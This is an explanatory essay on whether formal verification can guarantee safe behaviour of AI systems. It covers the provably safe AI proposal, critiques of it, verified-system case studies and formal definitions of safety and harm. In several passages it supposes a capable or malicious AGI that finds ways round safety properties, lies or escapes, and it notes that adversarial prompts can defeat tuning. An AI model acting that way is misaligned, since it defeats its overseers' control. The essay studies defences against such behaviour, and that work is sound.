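# Whether formal verification can guarantee that an AI system, or a human brain, will always behave safely

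## What formal verification is, and the objection to relying on it for whole AI systems

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and critical software. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed using it for a much larger task, keeping humans in control of AI systems that are more capable than they are. Critics doubt that any proof could do this. One asked in 2024 whether anybody could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe, and the reasons behind that question apply equally to large neural networks.

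### Specification, model, proof and checker

*Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) reduces the correctness of software to a list of things people want the program to do and a logical proof that it does them. Once someone writes this list in an exact formal language, it is called the specification. The proof also needs a model of the system, which is a mathematical description of its possible states, its starting state, and every way it can pass from one state to the next.

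Take a conveyor belt with a motor at each end. If the motors pull in opposite directions the belt tears, so the engineer wants a controller that never runs them that way. Write *a* for the command to the left motor and *b* for the command to the right motor. Each command is +1 (forward), −1 (reverse) or 0 (off), and both start at 0. Requests arrive one at a time, and the controller follows two rules:

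- A request to stop a motor sets that motor's command to 0.
- A request to run a motor in direction *d* sets its command to *d*, provided that the other motor's command is 0 or *d*. Otherwise nothing changes.

The specification is that *a* and *b* never have opposite signs (*a* × *b* ≥ 0). The number of possible request sequences is unlimited, so nobody can try them all. Instead, the proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In this case, the specification itself works as the invariant.

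At the start, 0 × 0 = 0, so the condition holds. Now suppose it holds just before some request arrives. If the request is to stop a motor, one of the two numbers becomes 0 and so does the product. If it is to run a motor and the controller carries it out, the other command is either 0, which makes the product 0, or *d*, which makes the product *d* × *d* = 1. If the controller drops the request, the product stays as it was. The condition therefore holds after the request too, and by induction it holds after any number of requests in any order. (With only nine combinations of commands a computer could also list them all. Invariants become necessary when the states are too many to list.)

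The proof would fail if the controller checked each request on arrival but switched the motor a tenth of a second later. Suppose both motors are off and a request arrives to run the left motor forward. It passes because the right motor is off. Before the left motor starts, another request arrives to run the right motor in reverse, and it passes because the left motor is still off. Once both commands take effect, *a* = +1 and *b* = −1, and the belt tears. The proof fails at the step where a pending command takes effect, because *a* × *b* ≥ 0 before that step no longer implies *a* × *b* ≥ 0 after it.

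The fix is to check each request against the other motor's pending command as well as its current one. The invariant must also say that no command for one motor, current or pending, opposes any command for the other. This condition is stronger than the specification, and such conditions can be hard to find. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers have to supply some of them as hints.

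The theorem is about the two numbers *a* and *b*. A heavy motor keeps turning for a while after its command drops to 0, and the model does not include this motion.

A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a finished proof, whoever or whatever produced it. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, but checking a given string is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of the verifier for MetaMath, a system for writing formal mathematics. The verifier is about 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in the standard set theory on which mathematicians build the rest of their subject.

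Much of the case for using AI in verification rests on proofs being far easier to check than to find. An AI can search for a proof by methods nobody understands, because the checker will reject a wrong proof. Breaking a proof into lemmas shortens the search. For example, splitting a proof of 40 binary symbols into two independent parts of 20 cuts the number of candidates from about 1.1 trillion to about 2.1 million. By 2022 a machine-learning system from Meta had proved 82.6% of the theorems in the MetaMath library, and Tegmark and Omohundro took results like this as a sign that AI would soon prove properties of programs far faster than people do. They proposed letting AI write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

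### Why clean tests are weaker than a proof

Developers release most software on the basis of testing, which can support a statistical guarantee. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives, and a tester runs it *n* times on inputs drawn independently from the same stream. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

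After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is therefore 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. That is low enough for many products, but a system that runs a million times a day could stay within the bound and still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

The derivation assumes that the inputs in use come from the same stream as the inputs in the test, and an adversary breaks that assumption. With the faulty controller that has the delayed switch, operators who wait for the belt to respond before pressing another button never send two requests within a tenth of a second. Ten thousand sessions with these operators could pass without incident, and the bound of 0.0003 would be correct for them. Somebody who wants to tear the belt sends both requests together and succeeds every time. No number of sessions with patient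 operators would have revealed that failure rate of 1.

The proof for the original controller needs no assumption about which requests are likely, because the induction runs over every request in the model. It does assume that an attacker can only send requests, in any order, and cannot reach the wiring. Specialists call the set of attackers a guarantee covers its adversary class, and define it by what those attackers can see, do and compute.

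Language models raise the same issue at a larger scale. Developers tune them with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that any such process leaves the model open to adversarial prompts if it makes unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it. If so, a low failure rate on ordinary prompts does not protect against a user who searches for prompts that cause failures.

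### The claim of 2023 and the exchange of 2024

The full title of the 2023 paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do at least as well as people across most kinds of intellectual work. The abstract is a little more careful, calling provable safety the only path which *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, and the section that argues the point qualifies it with "likely".

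That argument starts from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of such a system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. So people need technology for which a safety proof exists, and they need the proof written out and checked, because an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence but cannot prove a falsehood.

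Under the paper's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary software, and attach to each program a proof that it meets its specification. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Secure hardware would run only programs that carry such proofs. These programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help them make sure nothing was left out.

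The paper proposes starting with properties that are easy to state, such as a guarantee that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It puts off the question of how to specify a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct". The paper still argues that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. It describes alignment, the attempt to make a model's behaviour match human preferences through training, as valuable but inadequate, partly because people with bad intentions can take an openly released model and run it as they please.

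In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long critique of this paper and of guaranteed safe AI, the wider family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dickson accepted that verification removes bugs from software but doubted most of the proposals' further claims. Proofs, Dickson argued, apply to symbol systems, not physical machines, so a customer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser has no simple way to check that the proof describes the machine they have. Dickson also argued that the most serious threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely or measure in enough detail to start a simulation. AI good enough to fill those gaps would, in Dickson's view, probably arrive too late to help. Dickson concluded that people should not expect strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

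*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from October 2024, made the related argument that combining a world model, a specification and a verifier shifts the problem rather than solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough.

Omohundro defended the proposal in the comments under Dickson's critique, where a reader asked him about the brain. The reader thought the approach could hardly begin to make AGI safe, because it is so hard to define which arrangement of atoms counts as safe and to predict what a complex set of neural networks will do. Omohundro replied that he wanted to protect infrastructure against specified classes of attacker. The reader welcomed this as something that might usefully supplement alignment, but considered it a partial solution at best.

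### The objection as an argument

Written out, the reader's objection runs as follows.

- (a) To guarantee that a system will always behave safely, one needs a definition of which arrangements of atoms are safe.
- (b) One also needs a prediction of what the system's complex neural networks will do.
- (c) Neither the definition nor the prediction can be had.
- (d) So verification can supplement alignment but cannot replace it.

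In the conveyor-belt proof, both requirements took a few lines. The definition was *a* × *b* ≥ 0, and the prediction was the two rules the controller uses to handle requests. The objection is that nobody can write an equivalent definition and prediction for an AGI operating freely in the world, or for a person.

The guarantee requires both. The reader relied on this point and added that defining safety would probably remain a problem even if the AGI consisted of well-designed algorithms with no neural network. This matters for the 2023 plan because replacing networks with readable code makes prediction easier but doesn't by itself define which outcomes are acceptable.

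The conclusion depends on an unstated premise that alignment is good enough to be the main safeguard without a guarantee. If no guarantee is available, verification cannot replace alignment, but alignment may still not be good enough. The reader evidently thought that it might be. Tegmark and Omohundro deny this because they think anything short of proof will eventually fail against a capable adversary. The two sides could therefore agree entirely about what verification can do today and still disagree about what to build.

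### What "guarantee", "always" and "safely" can mean

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark asked for safety to be "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics make harm impossible, not in the weaker sense of persuading some judge. A theorem like the one about the conveyor belt shows only that the commands never oppose each other if the controller behaves as the model describes. People also use "guarantee" for a bound on probability, such as less than one chance in a million per year, which again holds only relative to a model. The 2023 paper lists proofs of such bounds among its open problems. An argument that no one can make harm physically impossible doesn't show that no one can prove a useful bound.

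"Always" can mean for every input, at every time or in every circumstance. The belt proof covers every finite sequence of requests, so in one respect its guarantee could not be stronger. But the proof no longer applies if a transistor fails or somebody rewires the cabinet. When people ask whether a brain would always do something safe, they usually mean in every situation its owner might meet, including those nobody has thought of.

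The formal and ordinary meanings differ most for the word "safely". In formal methods, a safety property is a requirement that something never happens, so any violation can be identified at a definite moment. One example is the requirement that the two commands never oppose each other. A controller that never starts either motor satisfies it, because the requirement that a motor eventually starts when asked is a separate kind of property, called liveness. In ordinary speech, "safely" means something broader and vaguer. Both motors can run forward, with *a* × *b* = 1 and the specification satisfied, while the belt drags a worker's sleeve into the rollers.

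The phrase "cannot be had" in step (c) also needs careful reading. Dickson's conclusion was about the near term and rested on the current state of physics, biology and brain mapping. The reader offered an intuition about difficulty and gave no timeframe. Neither claimed to have shown that defining safety or predicting a network's behaviour is impossible in principle, which would require a different kind of argument.

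## What a proof about a physical machine establishes

The conveyor-belt theorem covers only the commands, but a factory owner wants to know that the belt won't tear. That also depends on the motors, relays and wiring behaving as the model describes. Nobody can prove from axioms that they will. Engineers support this claim by measuring and testing, and it may be false. If the left motor coasts forward for a second after its command drops to 0, and the right motor starts in reverse during that second, the belt tears even though the theorem is true.

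Therefore, nobody should be more confident in the machine than in how well the model matches it. In the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued about how much this matters, and Dickson and Omohundro discussed many of the same points in 2024.

### The moonrise at Thule and the dispute of 1988

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof of the program would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers' model of the sky had no moon in it. A specification based on that model would also have left out the moon, so the program could have met it perfectly and still reported an attack.

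Smith distinguished the program, the model and the world. Logicians had a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody had one of how models relate to the world. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and programmers write both in terms of the same model. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness, and proposed the name "relative consistency". He added that simulations have the same limitation, because they also run on the model.

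His example of a refrigerator shows how much a model may have to include. Suppose a contract requires the inside to stay between 3 and 6 °C. The refrigerator will fail to meet this requirement if a customer unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. The supplier would blame the customer, but to exclude such cases the specification has to define proper use, so the model must describe part of the kitchen as well as the refrigerator.

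James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) argued that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer reasoned that people can prove things about algorithms because these are logical structures, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, and people can learn what it will do only from experience. He was mainly criticizing Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that one can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text.

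Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), accusing Fetzer of attacking a position nobody held. They said verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer answered that absolute verification is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, and that the relative verification that does apply to them is inconclusive.

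Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reviewed the calmer replies, which were mostly about how much it matters that a physical machine differs from its mathematical model. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) argued that physical logic gates behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that the difference matters little. They wrote that anyone who denies the connection must also deny that mathematical models can be useful in physics. Dobson and Randell treated a proof as evidence. It rules out certain kinds of error, but experience can always falsify the claim that a program will execute correctly.

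Barwise regarded verification as a branch of applied mathematics, with the same limits as the rest of it. He called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought that models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. He worried more about models of a computer's surroundings, because many bugs come from situations that the designers failed to foresee. A good model of a user might have to cover her beliefs and desires, which he thought was much harder than modelling the solar system.

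The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection applies. If he meant the description, the proof is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate.

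The two sides were closer than their letters suggest, since neither defended the idea that a theorem can be about a physical machine. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. Smith had said nearly the same thing in 1985. The open empirical question was how well verified systems work and where they fail.

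### How verified systems have fared

seL4 is one of the best-known verified programs. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

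The developers have since shortened that list. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled binary against the proof, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's project overview, the remaining assumptions concern assembly code, start-up code, the interface to the machine, the hardware, and devices that access memory directly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in low-level parts such as cache handling, which people have reviewed by hand. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, considers hardware correct if nobody has tampered with it, it works to its specification, and it runs within its operating conditions, so the proof doesn't cover an overheated processor.

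The developers say they could in theory remove all of the specific low-level assumptions, and other research groups have already verified assembly code and hardware management functions. But even if a chip's design is fully verified, somebody still has to check whether the manufactured chip matches it.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that must keep consistent copies of the same data. By reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs:

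| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One of the Chapar bugs shows how a true theorem can fail to protect users. Chapar was supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Suppose one user stores "NA" under one name, then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network then delivers the "NA" message again, the server reapplies it and overwrites "Request". A third user sees the reply but not the request it answered. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

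A bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside the text of a request, and the server then gave wrong answers to later requests. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. Most of the 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for this code, and it detected 13 of the 16.

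The study also contains good evidence for verification. During a project that lasted more than eight months, the researchers searched specifically for protocol faults, which are common in mature unverified systems, and found none. But the sample was small, and the study excluded faults in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware, so it can't show how often those fail.

Proofs about vehicles depend on wider assumptions. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of it in 2015. A commenter on Dickson's critique cited this work as evidence that such methods are mature. The proof covers part of the problem. It assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults, so it doesn't apply if a pilot ignores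 the advice or an elevator jams. The researchers used simulations to study many of the issues they found through the proof.

Dickson made a similar point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults. Mars missions have failed about half the time. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, so eliminating all software risk would still leave about 80%.

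An attack called Rowhammer exploits a physical effect that the usual digital model of computer memory leaves out. In that model, memory is a grid of bits that change only when a program writes to them. But in dense memory chips, rapid repeated access to some cells can disturb the electric charge in nearby cells and flip their bits. An attacker can use this to obtain secret keys, even if every program on the machine meets its specification in the digital model. Omohundro, who raised the example, would like chips that provably behave as the digital model describes. For the faulty chips already in use, he suggested modelling the electrical effect and rewriting programs so that they provably never trigger it.

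Older engineering models have the same kind of limits. Ohm's law treats a component's resistance as constant. The same blogger repeats an example from the computer scientist David Parnas, in which an engineer uses the law to check a circuit, but the circuit later overheats, its resistance changes, and it fails. An engineer who knows the safe temperature range can design for it, though an attacker who knows the range can try to push the circuit out of it.

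### Which machine, and in what state

Predicting what a physical system will do requires knowing its present state as well as its laws, and Dickson doubted that anyone could measure human bodies and minds closely enough. In Dickson's view, predicting the harm from a new virus, for instance, would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one specially simplified cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping the brain is a similar problem.

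One commenter objected that Dickson had chosen a much harder problem than the proposals he was criticising. Proving that a DNA synthesiser won't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a patient. The objection is fair for that machine because the property being proved concerns what the machine makes rather than what happens to people afterwards. It doesn't help anyone who wants a proof that no harm will follow.

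Dickson's other worry, that the proof may not describe the actual machine, applies to the narrow property too. The synthesiser might have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Checking might require taking it apart down to its smallest components, and giving inspectors that much access creates security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no machine to take apart and can't tell whether the system at the other end is the one in the proof. Dickson concluded that guarantees about deployed machines would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

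Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is tamper-evident hardware. Each device holds a secret cryptographic key, and sensors erase the key if anyone opens or alters the device. A buyer could send the device a random number and ask for a signature that only the key can produce. A valid signature is evidence that the manufacturer made the device and that nobody has opened it since.

The buyer no longer needs to inspect every transistor, but must believe that the manufacturer built the device as designed and kept no copy of the key, and that the sensors detect every kind of tampering the attacker can attempt. These are still claims about physical objects, but they are easier to investigate because they concern one small component that a manufacturer can build in large numbers and let outside experts attack. A commenter noted that secure chips sold today carry no such proofs, and that buyers accept them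 because they rarely face a truly determined adversary.

### What bridges show

Dickson accepted that people might get guarantees about "rough approximations" of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges, some centuries old, and that engineers design new ones with confidence using equations, simulations and tables of material properties. They also know the conditions under which their models hold. He proposed writing the design rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, so that anyone could check a proof that a design follows the rules.

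Engineers can build safe bridges using approximate models because they allow for error. They could do the same with the conveyor belt. Suppose tests show that a motor never coasts for more than two seconds. The controller can wait three seconds after switching one motor off before it runs the other in the opposite direction. The new proof then needs only the premise that the motor coasts for less than three seconds, not a prediction of how it slows down. The extra second leaves room for a worn bearing or a poor measurement. A model can be wrong about nearly every detail and still support a true conclusion, as long as the errors stay within the margin.

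Another commenter pointed out that the design rules work for people who want their bridges to stand up, and that someone who wanted a collapse could follow every rule and exploit the cases the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why he wanted proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. The record of bridges strongly supports relying on approximate models in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence that those models stay reliable when a capable designer is looking for faults in them.

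Omohundro also cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024, killing six people, after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship would not lose power. In a circuit diagram the power supply never fails, so a proof based on the diagram is trivial and useless. A proof from basic physics is infeasible. A proof at any level in between covers only the threats that somebody thought to list. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but people can use them to bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

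### Whether known physics is enough

Dickson also claimed that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules from which to derive proofs. Omohundro disagreed, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that physicists already have the theory underlying everyday life. This "core theory" combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity in weak fields. It applies at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Cosmic rays can far exceed the theory's limit, but Omohundro thought an attacker would find such energies extremely hard to produce.

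One commenter offered to bet against the claim and gave the freezing of water as an example. Nobody has derived the details of freezing from quantum field theory alone. Someone who knew the theory but had never seen an experiment on ice could not predict the forms that water takes under high pressure. The commenter said that engineers use different approximations for optical fibre and for friction, and rely on measurements to make them work.

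Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulation, replied that an imaginary computer of unlimited power could calculate water's freezing point correctly from the known laws. Two very different measurements of a basic constant in the theory of light and electrons agree to one part in a hundred million. An unknown effect strong enough to change how water freezes would almost certainly have shown up in such experiments. But real supercomputers can simulate only about two protons or neutrons, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. The commenter defended Carroll's claim about the laws but probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

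The defence of Carroll is persuasive that physicists know the relevant laws, although the evidence for large systems is indirect, because nobody can calculate what the theory predicts for, say, turbulent flow and compare the answer with experiment. Verification, however, depends mainly on whether anyone can derive the consequences of those laws. A proof about a motor has to start from equations for motors, which engineers trust largely because they have tested them on motors. Dickson's argument therefore still holds if Carroll is right, but it should claim that derivations are missing rather than rules.

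Some consequences are easy to derive without a simulation. Omohundro's example was a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. The weight's position *x* and velocity *v* obey *m* d*v*/d*t* = −*kx*, and the energy is *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*². Its rate of change is *v*(*m* d*v*/d*t* + *kx*), which is zero by the equation of motion, so the energy never changes. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point.

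In the model, this limit holds forever. It answers part of the complaint about initial conditions, because the proof needs only an upper limit on the weight's energy, not its starting position or speed. Friction would reduce the energy and leave the limit valid, but a push from outside could invalidate it. A commenter thought it highly unlikely that complex cognitive systems built from neural networks would have such neat simplifications. Omohundro accepted that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict, but argued that people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

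### How small errors add up

Suppose that at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps, the probability that the model describes the machine wrongly is at most *e*. The probability that it is right at the first step is then at least 1 − *e*. Each further step multiplies this lower bound by 1 − *e*, so the probability that it is right at all *n* steps is at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* equal to one in a million, this bound is about 0.99 after 10,000 steps and about 0.37 after a million. A controller that takes 100 steps a second reaches a million in under three hours. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a million steps, *e* must be about one in a hundred million. For any fixed *e* above zero, the bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows. This does not mean the machine will fail, since many errors are harmless and *e* is only an upper limit. But even if a theorem covers every step in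 the model, it gives no assurance about the machine over an unlimited number of steps.

Some uncertainty doesn't build up in this way. An engineer may be 99.9% sure that a design omits no important effect. If the engineer is right, that remains true as long as the machine and its surroundings don't change, so the 99.9% applies to a million steps as much as to one. The mistake at Thule was in the model from the beginning, but it only showed when the moon rose where the system could detect it.

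Detecting departures from the model can also help. If the machine detects 999 of every 1,000 and stops safely each time, the chance of an undetected error falls from one in a million per step to one in a billion, and the bound for a million steps rises from 0.37 to 0.999. Omohundro wanted infrastructure that could detect attempts to push it outside the range where its models hold. A machine that stops whenever it detects a departure sometimes stops when its owner would like it to run. The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true of a conveyor belt but not of an aircraft in flight.

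A value of *e* measured in ordinary use may not hold under attack, because an attacker can choose the steps. Bit flips may rarely happen by accident in a memory chip, but a Rowhammer attacker creates the conditions that cause them. The figure of one in a million is valid against an attacker only if it holds for every step the attacker can cause.

A theorem can therefore use "always" in its full sense, but a claim about a machine needs a time period, a probability and a list of conditions. For the conveyor belt, the claim might be that, with probability at least 0.999, the motors will not pull against each other at any time in ten years, as long as nobody opens the cabinet and no motor coasts for more than three seconds.

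## Defining a safe state of the world

The claim about the conveyor belt includes a time period and a probability, but it covers only two motors. Nobody has defined safety for the whole factory. Under step (a) of the reader's objection, a guarantee would need such a definition for every arrangement of atoms in the world.

### Staying inside a set of safe states

Let *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, … be the successive states of the world, and let *K* be the set of states that count as safe. A system always behaves safely if every *x*ₜ is in *K* in every course of events that the model of the world allows. If the model includes chance, safety is instead measured by the probability that the states stay in *K*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general safety specification, which takes a world model and a policy (the rule by which an AI chooses its actions) and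 returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or bounds that number.

A proof needs more than a perfect definition of *K*. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It hasn't hit anything, so its state is in *K*. But at speed *v* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/16 = 25 metres, so it cannot avoid the wall. The proof therefore needs a smaller set inside *K*, the states in which the distance *d* to the wall is at least *v*²/(2*a*). Under full braking, *d* and *v*²/(2*a*) both shrink at the rate *v*, so the condition remains true. A controller that brakes fully as soon as the two are equal keeps the car in this set.

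The proof uses the predicate "the distance is at least *v*²/(2*a*)", a test that is true or false of each state. It covers more arrangements of atoms than anyone could list, without mentioning atoms. Engineers routinely write specifications this way, so the premise is wrong if it means that somebody must describe safety atom by atom.

"Harm" is harder to define than a distance because no measurement that anyone can repeat ties it to the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

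A safety requirement on the whole system can sometimes avoid a concept that nobody can define. For example, no one can specify which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but a rule that a moving car must stay two metres away from every object refers only to positions and still protects pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach where it works. A proof that the car follows the rule must still assume something about how often the car's sensors miss an object, and the rule doesn't prevent harm without contact, such as blocking an ambulance.

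### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal way to classify requirements such as "always stay in *K*". It treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

A set *P* of state sequences is a safety property if every sequence *σ* outside *P* has a finite beginning *α* such that *αβ* is outside *P* for every continuation *β*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning *α* has at least one continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*.

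Staying in *K* is a safety property for any choice of *K*, because a sequence that violates it has a first state outside *K*, and nothing that happens later can undo that. "Every patient who calls a nurse eventually gets one" is a liveness property, because a nurse may still come however long the patient has waited. If the hospital adds a ten-minute deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property, because it has been violated once ten minutes pass without a nurse arriving. Many of the duties people expect of a safe system have deadlines like this, so "always behaves safely" can cover duties to act as well as prohibitions.

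Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *Q* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and let *L* contain every sequence except those in *Q* but not in *P*. Then *Q* and *L* have exactly the sequences in *P* in common. If *L* weren't a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all of its continuations in *Q* but outside *P*. Removing those continuations from *Q* would leave a smaller safety property that still contains *P*, which contradicts the choice of *Q*.

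Separating safety from liveness is useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed formally in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* why invariants suit safety properties. To prove a liveness property, a programmer looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of patients ahead in the queue.

None of this helps anyone decide what belongs in *K*. The 1985 definition requires only that a bad thing, if it happens, happen at an identifiable point, and Alpern and Schneider remarked that good and bad things are not well-defined concepts. They could prove theorems about all safety properties without knowing what is bad, but a person who wants a guarantee about one machine has to know what counts as bad for that machine.

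### A causal definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have proposed a formal definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues restate a version of it. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable from the variables that influence it. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable to a different value by hand and recalculates everything downstream of it. An action *x* rather than *x*′ causes an outcome *o* rather than *o*′ if the outcome would have been *o*′ had the action been *x*′. (The full definition of causation is more complicated.)

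The model also gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the context. The action *x* causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- Some alternative action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

Without the first condition, the definition would count every missed opportunity to help as harm. Without the second, it would count a patient's death as harm caused by the surgeon even when no treatment could have prevented it.

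A hard case arises when a system allocates one donated kidney. Ana is first on the waiting list and Ben is second. Either of them would have a utility of 0.9 with the kidney and 0.2 without it. The system gives the kidney to Ana. Ben would have had a higher utility if the system had chosen him, so the second condition holds, and whether the system harmed him depends entirely on the default.

If the default is 0.9 for both patients, the system harmed Ben by giving the kidney to Ana. Giving it to Ben would have harmed Ana, and giving it to nobody would have harmed both, so no action meets the specification "never cause harm". If the default is 0.2 for both, the system harmed nobody, but it would also have harmed nobody by throwing the kidney away. A default of 0.9 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben gives the sensible verdict that giving the kidney to Ana harms no one, while giving it to Ben or to nobody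 harms her.

But those last defaults come from the waiting list, so applying the definition only works out the consequences of an earlier decision about who was entitled to the kidney. The definition is still useful, because it replaces a vague word with a calculation and requires people to state their moral judgement as a number that others can dispute. It also shows how much the verdict depends on the world model. Even a complete recording of the hospital would not show whether the system harmed Ben, because it would not include what would have happened if he had received the kidney. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as a starting point, and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

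### Three rules for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters typed into a computer. Laboratories can buy one for a few thousand dollars, and Omohundro complained in 2024 that many suppliers sold them with no control over what the machines make. Both sides of the dispute have used the machine as a test case, but often with different rules in mind.

The broadest rule is that the machine makes nothing harmful to humans. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something close to this as an example problem, in which an AI verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The world model would have to describe "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", and nobody has such a model. A sequence might do harm as the genome of a new virus, or because someone inserts it into human cells. A proof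 would have to exclude every such route. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thought this amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and estimated that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Better biology would not fully fix the broad rule, because many useful sequences could do harm in the wrong hands or at the wrong dose. The machine can make very little if "harmful" means harmful in some possible use, but if it means harmful in the actual use, the proof requires predicting what the customer will do.

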